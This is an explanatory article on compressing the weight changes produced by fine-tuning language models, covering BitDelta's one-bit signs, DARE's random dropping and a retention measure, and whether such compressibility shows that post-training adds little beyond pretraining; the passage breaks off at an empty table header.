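# Compressibility of fine-tuning weight changes as evidence that post-training adds little

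## What is a weight delta, and why would its compressibility matter?

A weight delta is the difference between a language model's weights after fine-tuning and its weights before. Since 2023 researchers have found that they can compress many deltas heavily and still recover much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Some of them take this as evidence that fine-tuning adds little to what the model had already learned. Whether they are right matters for AI alignment because developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and give answers people prefer.

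### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units, that predicts what follows a stretch of text. Weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. Most of the weights sit in rectangular grids called weight matrices. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by its matrices and passes the result on. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion weights. It contains many matrices of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, each holding nearly 17 million weights.

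Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For the largest models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that same base, gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

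Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into the model people use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, lists the stages in their usual order, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. This stage keeps the base model's training objective, next-token prediction, and changes only the text.

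In preference training, which comes next, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those judgements to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a variant that takes less compute because it skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

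The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Successful attempts earn a reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely. "Fine-tuning" is the older, looser word for any of these stages.

### The delta and its compression

Take one weight matrix from the base model and the matrix in the same position from the fine-tuned model, and subtract entry by entry:

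$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

If a weight is 0.0310 before fine-tuning and 0.0317 afterwards, its entry in the delta is 0.0007. Adding the delta back to the base weights restores the fine-tuned model exactly. Names for the delta vary. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls its entries "delta parameters", while *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (Ryu, Seo and Yoo, 2023) uses the term "weight residuals".

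Subtraction alone saves no space, because the delta has one entry for every weight in the model. The saving comes from lossy compression, which permanently discards detail, as JPEG does with a photograph. An engineer replaces Δ with an approximation, Δ̂, that takes less space to store, then runs the model with the weights W_base + Δ̂, keeping the base weights at full precision.

In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) sort delta-compression methods into quantization, pruning and low-rank approximation. Quantization stores each entry with fewer bits. *BitDelta*, by Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), uses a single bit for each entry's sign. Pruning sets most entries to zero, and DARE, by Yu and colleagues, chooses those entries at random. Low-rank approximation stores a large matrix as the product of much thinner ones.

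Two quantities describe how much a method compresses a delta. Bits per weight is the average storage used per entry. Released models commonly use 16 bits, so at that precision the delta for a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. The compression ratio is the size of the compressed delta divided by its size at full precision. Storing one bit per entry gives a ratio of 1/16 and shrinks the 14-gigabyte delta to just under 0.9 gigabytes. A smaller ratio means more compression, though engineers often give the inverse and write "16 times smaller".

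### Measuring what survives

A compression ratio of 1/16 means little without a measure of how much performance is lost. Reporting the compressed model's benchmark score as a percentage of the fine-tuned model's score can overstate how well compression works, because it includes points the base model would have scored anyway. Suppose the base model scores 39 on a test, the fine-tuned model 45 and the compressed model 40. The compressed model keeps 89% of the fine-tuned model's score, but only one of the six points that fine-tuning added. Deleting the delta entirely would keep 87% of the score and require no storage for the delta.

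Retention measures the share of the gain that is left:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{compressed score} - \text{base score}}{\text{fine-tuned score} - \text{base score}}$$

In the example it is 1/6, or about 17%. Deleting the delta gives zero and a perfect copy gives 100%.

The gap between the two measures depends on how good the base model already was. Li and colleagues pruned deltas at random, as a crude baseline, to a compression ratio of 1/8. One of their models specialized in mathematics. Its base scored 5.45 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Fine-tuning raised the score to 88.93, and pruning lowered it to 9.70. The pruned model kept 11% of the fine-tuned score and 5% of the gain, so little was left by either measure. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the base already scored 58.74 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the fine-tuned model scored 74.13, and the pruned model scored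 60.09. Pruning therefore kept 81% of the fine-tuned score but only 9% of the gain.

Retention also has weaknesses. It can fall below zero, when the compressed model does worse than the base, and it can exceed 100%. A model compressed with the method Li and colleagues propose scored 75.88 on that same MMLU-Pro test, higher than the uncompressed model. When fine-tuning hardly changes a score, as often happens on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the denominator is close to zero and the measure becomes useless. Liu and colleagues report average scores on four such benchmarks of 60.53 for Llama 2 7B and 59.81 for its chat version. A compression method could discard everything the chat training did and still appear lossless on that average. Only tests on which fine-tuning clearly changed the score can show whether a compressed delta preserves that change.

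### Why engineers began to compress deltas

Research on compressing weight deltas started as a way to solve a storage problem. Developers routinely make many versions of one base model, for different tasks, customers or stages of revision, and every full fine-tune produces a complete new set of weights. According to *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025), a server has to store and load each version whole, and switching between versions takes up scarce memory on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, hosted more than 1.5 million in 2025, up from 500,000 a year earlier, according to *ZipLLM* (2025), which lists fine-tuning of open base models as one cause of the growth.

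Compressing deltas can reduce the storage needed for multiple versions of a model. If a model takes up M gigabytes, K separate versions take up K × M, while one base model with K deltas at compression ratio ρ takes up (1 + ρK) × M. At a ratio of 1/16, ten versions of a 14-gigabyte model need about 23 gigabytes instead of 140.

This line of research began with two papers in 2023. In May, Ryu and colleagues combined low-rank approximation with 4-bit storage to compress fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-Large, an older model for classifying text. Each version shrank from 1.36 gigabytes to 84 megabytes, while the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, fell from 89.4 to 89.2. They list no score for the base model, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from fine-tuning survived compression. Isik, Kumbong and colleagues presented *GPT-Zip* at a machine-learning workshop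 the same year. They compressed the deltas of four fine-tuned versions of OPT-1.3B, a small generative model, by cutting each entry to two bits and setting 95% of the entries to zero. They reported an overall reduction of up to 52 times, with no loss on several tasks and, in some cases, higher accuracy.

Work on delta compression soon moved from disk storage to live services. In December 2023, *FMZip*, from a group at ETH Zurich, proposed using it to serve many customers' models at once. A GPU keeps one base model in memory and swaps in a small delta for each request. Li and colleagues recently measured the memory savings with versions of Llama 3.1 8B on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Four uncompressed versions took up 63 gigabytes, and eight did not fit. With deltas compressed to one-eighth of their original size, sixteen versions fit in the same 63 gigabytes.

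Developers could avoid the problem by training a small change from the start. LoRA, the best-known way to do this, freezes the base weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices alongside each weight matrix. Many developers have preferred full fine-tuning, partly because LoRA can fall short of it on harder tasks such as mathematics and programming. Liu and colleagues examined 2,307 models with usable documentation on a public leaderboard and found that fewer than 20% were documented as using LoRA alone. For the rest, anyone who wants a small delta has to compress it after training.

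This engineering doesn't depend on a theory of what fine-tuning does to a model, because a delta that fits in less memory and still works is useful regardless of why it compresses.

### From small files to a claim about alignment

The theory came from a separate paper, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023), which proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution of formats is, roughly, one of the many writing styles the base model learned from its training text. Zhou and colleagues inferred a testable corollary, that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to produce it.

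Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, 750 from online forums and similar sites and 250 written by hand. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning. People compared its answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated the model's answer as good or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4 and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues took the result as strong support for the hypothesis.

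In that paper, "alignment" has the broad sense of turning a base model into a helpful assistant, and only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts involved toxic or malicious requests. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether a system's aims and conduct match what people intend, which involves much more than a helpful format.

The LIMA experiment supports the superficial alignment hypothesis with a count of training examples. Compressed deltas offer a different kind of support. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) calls this the parametric view, in which adaptation is superficial because only a few parameters need to change, and cites *BitDelta* among the evidence for it. The paper also objects that the hypothesis has never had a precise definition and proposes to restate it in bits.

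Put together, the argument from compression runs in three steps:

1. The weight delta compresses well: at a small compression ratio, most of the fine-tuning gain survives.
2. Fine-tuning therefore added little information to the model.
3. The aligned behaviour was therefore mostly present after pretraining, and post-training brought it out.

Liu and colleagues reason that because pretraining uses far more computation than fine-tuning, it is intuitive to assume that fine-tuning adds less new information and that the delta should compress. When it did, they took this as a sign of "potential redundancy" in what fine-tuning had added. Yu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, writing that their results confirm that supervised fine-tuning "primarily unlocks the abilities of pre-trained LMs, rather than introducing new capabilities".

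Each step makes a different kind of claim. The first is a measurement of how well a delta compresses, and the result can vary with the model, the method and the test. The second, that fine-tuning added little information, is a claim about description length, the number of bits in a program or file that can reproduce a given result from the base model. The conclusion is about which stage of training the behaviour came from.

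If the compressibility of weight changes does show that post-training adds little, developers who want a model to behave differently would have to look mainly to pretraining, since post-training could only select from behaviors the model had already learned there. Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a rising share of recent capability gains to post-training techniques and to extra computation when models are used. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model. He expects developers to keep increasing the computation they put into post-training.

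## How much survives when only the signs of the changes are kept?

BitDelta reduces each entry of a weight delta to a plus or minus sign, which records whether fine-tuning raised or lowered that weight. It replaces the individual sizes of the changes with one common size per matrix. Liu and colleagues presented the method at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, in a paper subtitled "Your Fine-Tune May Only Be Worth One Bit", meaning one bit per weight.

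### Signs and a shared scale

For each weight matrix, BitDelta takes the delta Δ and writes +1 where an entry is positive and −1 everywhere else. It then multiplies this grid of signs by a scale factor α, the average absolute value of the matrix's N entries:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\Delta), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Suppose a matrix has four weights, and fine-tuning changed them by 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4 thousandths. The absolute values average 0.25, so the rebuilt delta is 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. Each entry is off by 0.05 or 0.15. The squared errors add up to 0.05, and the squares of the original entries add up to 0.30, so the compressed delta has lost 17% of the original's squared size.

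No other choice of signs and scale gives a smaller squared error. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, derived this result for image-recognition networks whose entire weights they stored as signs, and the same algebra covers deltas. Write b_i for the sign assigned to entry i. Because b_i² is always 1, the total squared error is

$$\sum_i(\Delta_i-\alpha b_i)^2 = \sum_i \Delta_i^2 \;-\; 2\alpha\sum_i b_i\Delta_i \;+\; N\alpha^2$$

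The signs appear only in the middle term. That term lowers the error most when every b_i matches the sign of its entry, which turns the sum into Σ|Δ_i|. What remains is a quadratic in α, and setting its derivative, −2Σ|Δ_i| + 2Nα, to zero gives the mean absolute value. Putting that value back into the formula gives the share of the squared size that the compressed delta loses:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{(\text{mean of } |\Delta_i|)^2}{\text{mean of } \Delta_i^2}$$

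The loss depends on how much the changes differ in magnitude, not on their overall size. If fine-tuning moved every weight by the same distance, the signs and a single scale would reproduce the changes perfectly. If the changes follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, and the loss is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%. The same figure appears in signal processing for receivers that record only the sign of an incoming signal. The error formula in *On the Mean Square Error Optimal Estimator in One-Bit Quantized Systems* (2022) reduces to it when the signal contains no noise.

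Sparse deltas lose much more. If fine-tuning changed only 1% of the weights, all by the same amount, the loss would be 99%. The format has no symbol for zero, so it spreads a small change over every weight in the matrix. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* lists the missing zero among the limitations of one-bit deltas.

The model can keep working despite a loss of 36% because the loss applies only to the delta, while the much larger base weights stay at full precision. The size of the error in the weights matters more than the number of bits used to store them. When Liu and colleagues used a method called QuIP# to store all the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat at two bits each, its score on the GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 22.74 to 10.77. When they compressed only the delta, to one bit per weight, the score was 20.24.

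### Tuning the scales

The scale α that best reproduces the weights may not best reproduce the model's behaviour. For normally distributed entries, the rebuilt delta is 64% of the true delta plus an error uncorrelated with it. Multiplying α by π/2 would restore the true delta to full strength but would raise the squared error from 36% to 57%. We can't tell from squared error in the weights which scale would make the better chatbot.

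Liu and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which they call scale distillation. The compressed model and the original fine-tuned model process the same text, and each produces logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. Training adjusts the scale factors to shrink the squared difference between the two sets of logits, while the base weights and the signs stay frozen.

This takes very little data. Liu and colleagues used 800 passages of 128 tokens each, about 100,000 tokens in total, from C4, a collection of general web text. They ran 200 steps with four passages per step, which took roughly ten minutes for a model with 70 billion weights. They found that the choice of text hardly matters, since so few numbers change and the target is the fine-tuned model's response to whatever text is used.

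Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with seven large matrices in each, so it has 224 scale factors, one for each matrix. Tuning these factors can only strengthen or weaken the effect of each matrix's signs. At 16 bits each, the factors take up 448 bytes, which leaves almost no room to store a skill such as arithmetic in them.

### The scores as retention

Liu and colleagues tested 17 fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion weights, built on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and MosaicML's MPT-7B. Some were trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, others with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a few had extra training to handle longer texts. Two of the eight benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), show clear gains from fine-tuning and have a published score for the base model.

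The table shows some of those scores as retention. "Untuned" means signs with the average absolute value as the scale, and "tuned" means the same signs after scale distillation.

| Fine-tuned model | TruthfulQA gain (points) | Untuned | Tuned | GSM8K gain (points) | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 6.36 | 34% | 94% | 9.17 | 51% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 7.05 | 68% | 93% | 10.39 | 102% | 88% |
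| Llama 2 70B Chat | 7.95 | −40% | 82% | −5.08 | – | – |
| WizardLM 13B | 10.27 | 78% | 95% | 19.64 | 98% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13.33 | 65% | 95% | −5.01 | – | – |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 4.74 | 16% | 77% | 31.08 | 64% | 64% |
| Dolphin 2.2.1 | 11.42 | 49% | 108% | 16.52 | 76% | 91% |
| MPT 7B Chat | 6.85 | 82% | 95% | 1.74 | – | – |

The dashes mark models whose GSM8K score fell or barely rose during fine-tuning. The selection leaves out the Vicuna 13B models because several of their published rows exactly repeat other models' figures, apparently through a copying error.

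With tuned scales, most of these models keep more than 90% of their TruthfulQA gain. Untuned scales give erratic results, and Llama 2 70B Chat is the extreme case. On TruthfulQA, its base model scores 44.82, the chat model 52.77 and the untuned version 41.63, which is below the base. On GSM8K, chat training had lowered the score from 52.69 to 47.61, and the untuned version dropped further, to 42.38. A delta that was merely too weak should have left the scores between those of the base and chat models, so the untuned delta damaged the model. Tuning adjusts 560 numbers in a model of 80 layers, and it raised the scores to 51.37 on TruthfulQA and 48.82 on GSM8K.

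The arithmetic results are less consistent. Scale distillation raised GSM8K retention for Llama 2 7B Chat but lowered it for the 13B version. OpenChat 3.5 has the largest gain in the table, 31 points over its Mistral base, and the one-bit delta lost 11 of those points with or without scale tuning. That loss is much larger than the one or two points that Liu and colleagues say typically separate models with tuned scales from the originals. It is consistent with the criticism in *Delta-CoMe*, which proposes a rival method, that BitDelta failed on mathematics and code.

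Small differences in these percentages mean little. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the score of a model that solves a fifth of them has a standard error of about one percentage point. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one point is 11% of the gain.

For conversation, Liu and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn requests on a ten-point scale. They give no MT-Bench scores for the base models, so retention can't be calculated. OpenChat 3.5 scored 7.74 before compression, 5.71 after compression with untuned scales, and 7.38 with tuned ones. One request was for a casual slogan of fewer than ten words for a bioenergy company. With untuned scales, Zephyr 7B, another Mistral fine-tune, wrote 17 stiff words, and GPT-4 gave it a 4. With tuned scales, it wrote a catchier line of exactly ten words and got an 8.

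### Benchmarks on which the base model already does well

The base model already does well on most of the other benchmarks, so scores on them can't show whether the delta survived. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and present TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MT-Bench as their main evidence.

A high score can even be a sign that compression failed. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scores 37.76 and its Instruct version scores 32.75. The untuned one-bit copy of Instruct scored 38.82, six points above Instruct itself. Liu and colleagues call this result abnormally high and attribute it to the strength of the base model. The tuned copy scored 31.54 and was more faithful because it reproduced the drop in score from the base model to Instruct.

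The same difficulty affects a test of BitDelta on newer models. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas* applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4-reasoning and averaged the scores on five multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning.

| Model | Uncompressed | One scale per matrix | One scale per row or column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.26 | 69.95 | 70.23 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.34 | 71.05 | 71.71 |
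| Phi-4-reasoning | 70.74 | 71.06 | 71.00 |

The last column shows the paper's own variant, which gives each row or column of a matrix its own scale. All the differences are under one point. But the paper lists no scores for the three base models, and five multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of a model like Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained to work through long problems. The results show that one-bit deltas don't harm general knowledge in newer models, but not how much of the post-training survives.

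### The layers that BitDelta leaves alone

BitDelta compresses only the matrices inside the model's layers. It keeps two others at 16 bits, which preserves all of fine-tuning's changes to them. These are the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final list into logits.

The input embedding and output matrices hold about 4% of the weights in Llama 2 7B, but because they are kept at full precision, they make up roughly two-fifths of the compressed file. Liu and colleagues therefore report a delta of 1.24 gigabytes, which is about 11 times smaller than the model instead of 16. In Llama 2 70B, the two matrices are a smaller share of the model, and the delta is 15 times smaller. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary four times as large as Llama 2's, and its one-bit delta in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas* takes up 2.97 gigabytes, of which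 the signs account for less than 0.9.

The output layer directly affects which word the model chooses, so keeping its changes exact could account for part of the retention in the table. A control that kept the changes to these two matrices and deleted all the others would measure that part, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

### Do the individual signs matter?

BitDelta works with one magnitude per matrix, so the entries' separate magnitudes must matter little. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*. They gave each entry a random magnitude from a distribution centred on the true average, and the models did about as well as with BitDelta's single value. When they shifted the average even slightly, scores on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a programming test fell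 steeply. The true average was close to the best value, which counts against the idea that untuned deltas just need to be made larger in every matrix. Scale distillation may help because it can adjust each matrix differently.

Some of the signs can also be changed with little loss. Tang and colleagues picked entries of the delta at random, multiplied them by a negative number and enlarged the rest to keep the average change the same. For example, a fifth of the entries could be multiplied by −0.5 and the others by 1.375. As long as the flipped share and the multiplier were small, the edited model performed close to the original. They conclude that the collective effect of the delta matters, rather than the direction in which any single weight moved. If so, even a file containing only the signs has more detail than the model's behaviour requires.

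### Adding further one-bit layers

Applying BitDelta again to the errors left by the first pass gives a closer copy. In the four-weight example, those errors are 0.05, 0.15, −0.05 and −0.15, and their average absolute value is 0.10. Adding a second grid of signs at that scale gives 0.35, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.35, which reduces the loss from 17% to about 3%. For normally distributed entries, the loss drops from 36% to 13%.

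Liu and colleagues repeated the process up to eight times on Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2 7B, and the additional bits brought almost no improvement. The base model scores 38.96 on TruthfulQA and Vicuna scores 50.36. The compressed versions scored 49.97 with one bit per weight, 49.69 with two and 50.15 with eight, so one bit kept 97% of Vicuna's gain over the base model and eight bits kept 98%. On GSM8K, the one-bit version scored 20.17, about a point above Vicuna's 19.03, and the eight-bit version scored 18.80.

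Tang and colleagues saw a larger benefit from additional bits on their newer models. They sorted the entries of the delta by size into groups and gave each group its own average. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose markedly as they added groups, and with sixteen groups, or four bits, the compressed models scored higher than the originals. Whether one bit is enough therefore depends on the model, and Liu and colleagues tried additional bits only on Vicuna, which was an easy case.

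### The claim about information

On their conference poster, Liu and colleagues go beyond their starting intuition about fine-tuning and attribute their method's success to "high mutual information between the base model and fine-tuned model weights". Mutual information is how much you learn about one thing, in bits, from knowing another. They don't measure it in the paper or on the poster, so the statement is an interpretation of the benchmark scores. It is probably true, because when fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, the fine-tuned weights can be predicted closely from the base weights. That would hold even if the small movements had completely changed the model's behaviour.

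One bit per weight also does not measure how much fine-tuning added. For Llama 2 7B it comes to about 6.5 billion bits, a number set by the size of the model. Liu and colleagues also compressed a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained with LoRA, which stores the change to each weight matrix as a pair of thin matrices, in this case of rank 16. The one-bit delta kept 97% of the TruthfulQA gain. But for a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, BitDelta's signs take up nearly 17 million bits, about eight times the 2 million needed to store the original LoRA pair exactly at 16 bits per number.

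## Why can nine in ten changes be dropped at random?

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", randomly sets most entries of a weight delta to zero and enlarges the rest. Yu and colleagues devised it to help merge fine-tuned models, because deltas that are mostly zeros interfere less when added together. They found that many models still worked with 90% of their delta entries removed.

The procedure needs no data or further training. It sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p, the drop rate. It then multiplies each remaining entry by 1/(1 − p), which is 10 at a drop rate of 90%, and adds the result to the base weights. Suppose fine-tuning raised ten weights by 0.0003 each. On average, nine of those changes become zero and the tenth becomes 0.003, so the expected total change is still 0.003.

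### The average output stays the same

Yu and colleagues justify the method with a short proof. Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so the delta's part of it is a sum of contributions, one for each input x_j:

$$s = \sum_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \Delta_j x_j$$

After dropping and rescaling, a contribution equals c_j/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. Its expected value is

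$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{c_j}{1-p} + p\cdot 0 = c_j$$

The expected value of the whole sum is then s, exactly what the full delta would have added.

This holds for every delta and every drop rate below 100%, including cases in which DARE ruins the model, so it can't explain why the method works. As Deng, Zhao and colleagues point out in *DARE the Extreme* (2024), it describes the average over many random draws, but an engineer makes one draw and runs the model with it. Whether DARE works therefore depends on how far a single draw is likely to be from the average.

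### The noise in a single draw

The expected square of a rescaled contribution is (1 − p) · c_j²/(1 − p)², or c_j²/(1 − p). Subtracting the square of its mean, c_j², leaves a variance of c_j² · p/(1 − p). Since the program drops each entry independently, the variances add:

$$\text{noise variance} = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

The same calculation applied to the weights gives an expected squared error in the delta of p/(1 − p) times the delta's squared size. At a drop rate of 90% that factor is 9, so the norm of the noise (the square root of its summed squares) is three times that of the delta. At 99% the norm is about ten times as large as the delta's. By this measure DARE copies the delta very poorly. Its squared error at a 90% drop rate is 900% of the delta's squared size, compared with 100% for deleting the delta altogether and about 36% for BitDelta when the delta is normally distributed.

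The model can still work after this because a layer adds up thousands of contributions. Take an output with 4,096 inputs whose contributions all have size c. If they share a sign, they add up to 4,096c. The noise at a 90% drop rate has a standard deviation of 3 × √4,096 × c, or 192c, so the sum is about 21 times as large as the noise. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and their sum is typically around 64c, while the noise is still 192c, three times as large.

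Even a slight majority of one sign among the contributions makes a large difference. The signal equals the noise when about 52% of the contributions have one sign and 48% the other, and it is five times the noise when the split is 62 to 38.

Random dropping can preserve the effect of fine-tuning only if that effect is spread over many entries of the delta that tend to push in the same direction on the inputs the model receives. If the effect came from one large entry, random dropping would delete it nine times in ten. The agreement doesn't all have to appear at a single output, because later layers combine thousands of outputs and can average out more of the noise.

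### How much the models lost

Yu and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion weights from three families: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath for mathematics and WizardCoder for programming. Most lost little performance at a drop rate of 90%. At 99%, WizardMath 70B still did well, while the 7B and 13B versions failed. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate higher drop rates. Wider layers should help, but width alone is unlikely to account for the difference, because Llama 2 70B has only twice as many inputs per layer as the 7B model, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by at most √2.

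In *DeltaDQ*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024) repeated the test and published exact scores. They compared random dropping with magnitude pruning, which keeps the largest entries, using GSM8K for the mathematics models and the programming test HumanEval for the others.

| Model | Uncompressed | Random, 1 in 8 kept | Random, 1 in 16 kept | Largest, 1 in 8 kept | Largest, 1 in 16 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
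| WizardMath 7B | 55.49 | 50.11 | 48.59 | 32.37 | 15.84 |
| WizardMath 13B | 63.83 | 63.07 | 61.78 | 55.99 | 39.72 |
| WizardMath 70B | 81.80 | 80.28 | 81.12 | 30.47 | 38.43 |
| WizardCoder 7B | 55.48 | 56.70 | 57.31 | 6.70 | 0.60 |
| WizardCoder 13B | 64.02 | 62.19 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.00 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.17 | 71.95 | 71.95 | 0.00 | 3.04 |

Liu and colleagues report base-model GSM8K scores of about 13.6 for Llama 2 7B and 52.7 for Llama 2 70B. With one entry in sixteen left, WizardMath 7B kept about 84% of its gain and WizardMath 70B about 98%, though these percentages are approximate because test set-ups differ between papers. The smaller model's score then fell quickly, to 46.09 with one entry in 32, 29.94 with one in 64 and 1.81 with one in 128.

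The results were less favourable for WizardLM 70B, a general assistant. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell sharply when 90% of the changes were dropped. Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction following draws on more general abilities and makes the entries depend on one another, so that random deletion disrupts them. The result is also an exception to their rule about size.

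Llama 2 7B Chat did even worse in *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025), where dropping 95% of its delta lowered its TruthfulQA score from 45.17 to 33.54. That is below the 38.96 that Liu and colleagues report for the base model. WizardMath 7B lost only about five of its 41.55 points on GSM8K at the same drop rate. The best evidence for DARE therefore comes from mathematics and programming models, but the superficial alignment hypothesis is mainly about assistants.

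The chat model's loss was avoidable, however. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* proposes a method that also drops 95% of the entries but spreads the drops evenly across large and small values, keeps more entries in layers where the changes vary most, and rescales the remaining ones less. The chat model compressed this way scored 46.14 on TruthfulQA, so 5% of the entries were enough to reproduce its performance on that benchmark.

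### Why rescaling helps

When Yu and colleagues dropped entries without rescaling the remaining ones to make them larger, scores fell noticeably at drop rates of 30% or 40%. They also compared the internal outputs of WizardMath 7B before and after compression using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. With rescaling, similarity stayed above 0.95 in every layer at a 90% drop rate. Without it, similarity fell to about 0.85 when they dropped half the entries and 0.68 when they dropped 90%.

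This comparison helps check whether the contributions agree in sign. At a 90% drop rate, leaving out the rescaling removes nine-tenths of the signal but makes the noise ten times smaller. If the signs were random, the version without rescaling would have about a third of the error of the rescaled one. Setting the two squared errors equal shows that rescaling helps a single output only when the delta's total effect on it is more than 3.3 times what random signs would typically produce. The similarities were measured across many layers, so they don't give the exact degree of agreement, but they are hard to explain if the contributions don't agree.

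Agreement among the contributions also explains why keeping only the largest entries does so badly. If the delta's entries follow a normal distribution, the largest tenth account for 44% of its squared size, so magnitude pruning approximates the fine-tuned weights far more closely than DARE does. But those entries account for only 26% of the summed absolute changes. When the contributions have the same sign, magnitude pruning therefore cuts their combined effect to about a quarter, while DARE preserves it on average.

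When only the largest entries are kept, multiplying them by 1/(1 − p) overcorrects. At a drop rate of 70%, the largest 30% of normally distributed entries hold 58% of the total magnitude, so multiplying them by 3.3 nearly doubles the original effect. Yu and colleagues tried this with 7B models, and the GSM8K score fell from 46.70 without rescaling to 0.37 with it.

Jiang and colleagues explain DARE's success differently. They found that the delta's contributions to an output vary much less, and cover a much narrower range, than those of the full weights, a property they call "balanced intermediate results". The noise from random dropping is therefore small next to the base model's own output, which protects the abilities the base already had. This alone doesn't protect what fine-tuning added, because shrinking every contribution by the same factor shrinks the signal from fine-tuning as much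 as the noise.

Their own method fits the idea of agreement better. It splits each row of the delta into groups and drops the same number of entries from each. This would remove the noise entirely if the contributions in a group were equal, but would hardly help if their signs were random. With one entry in eight kept, the method matched or beat DARE on all six models in the table, though usually by less than three points.

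### Rescaling less at very high drop rates

The factor 1/(1 − p) keeps the average output correct, but a smaller factor can give a smaller error. If an engineer multiplies the survivors by γ/(1 − p), the expected squared error in one output is

$$(1-\gamma)^2 s^2 + \gamma^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

The first term is the signal lost by rescaling too little, and the second is the noise. The error is smallest at

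$$\gamma = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2}$$

At a drop rate of 99%, with 4,096 equal contributions of the same sign, the best γ is 98%. If the signs are random, the best γ is about 1%, which amounts to discarding nearly all of the delta.

Deng and colleagues worked out the likely size of the noise and found the same dependence on p and the contributions. For drop rates above 50%, they bounded the error in an output below 2.7 standard deviations with 95% probability. They then searched for better scale factors by experiment, picking either the factor that scores best on labelled examples or, without labels, the one that brings the final layer's outputs closest to the original model's on a single batch of text. For BERT, an older and much smaller language model, the best factors at a 99% drop rate were about 56% of the standard one on a grammar task and 30% on a sentiment task.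 Both lie between the extremes of full agreement and random signs.

The next table gives GSM8K scores for four mathematics models, with one factor for the whole model chosen on labelled examples.

| Model | Uncompressed | 95% dropped, standard factor | 95% dropped, tuned factor | 99% dropped, standard factor | 99% dropped, tuned factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
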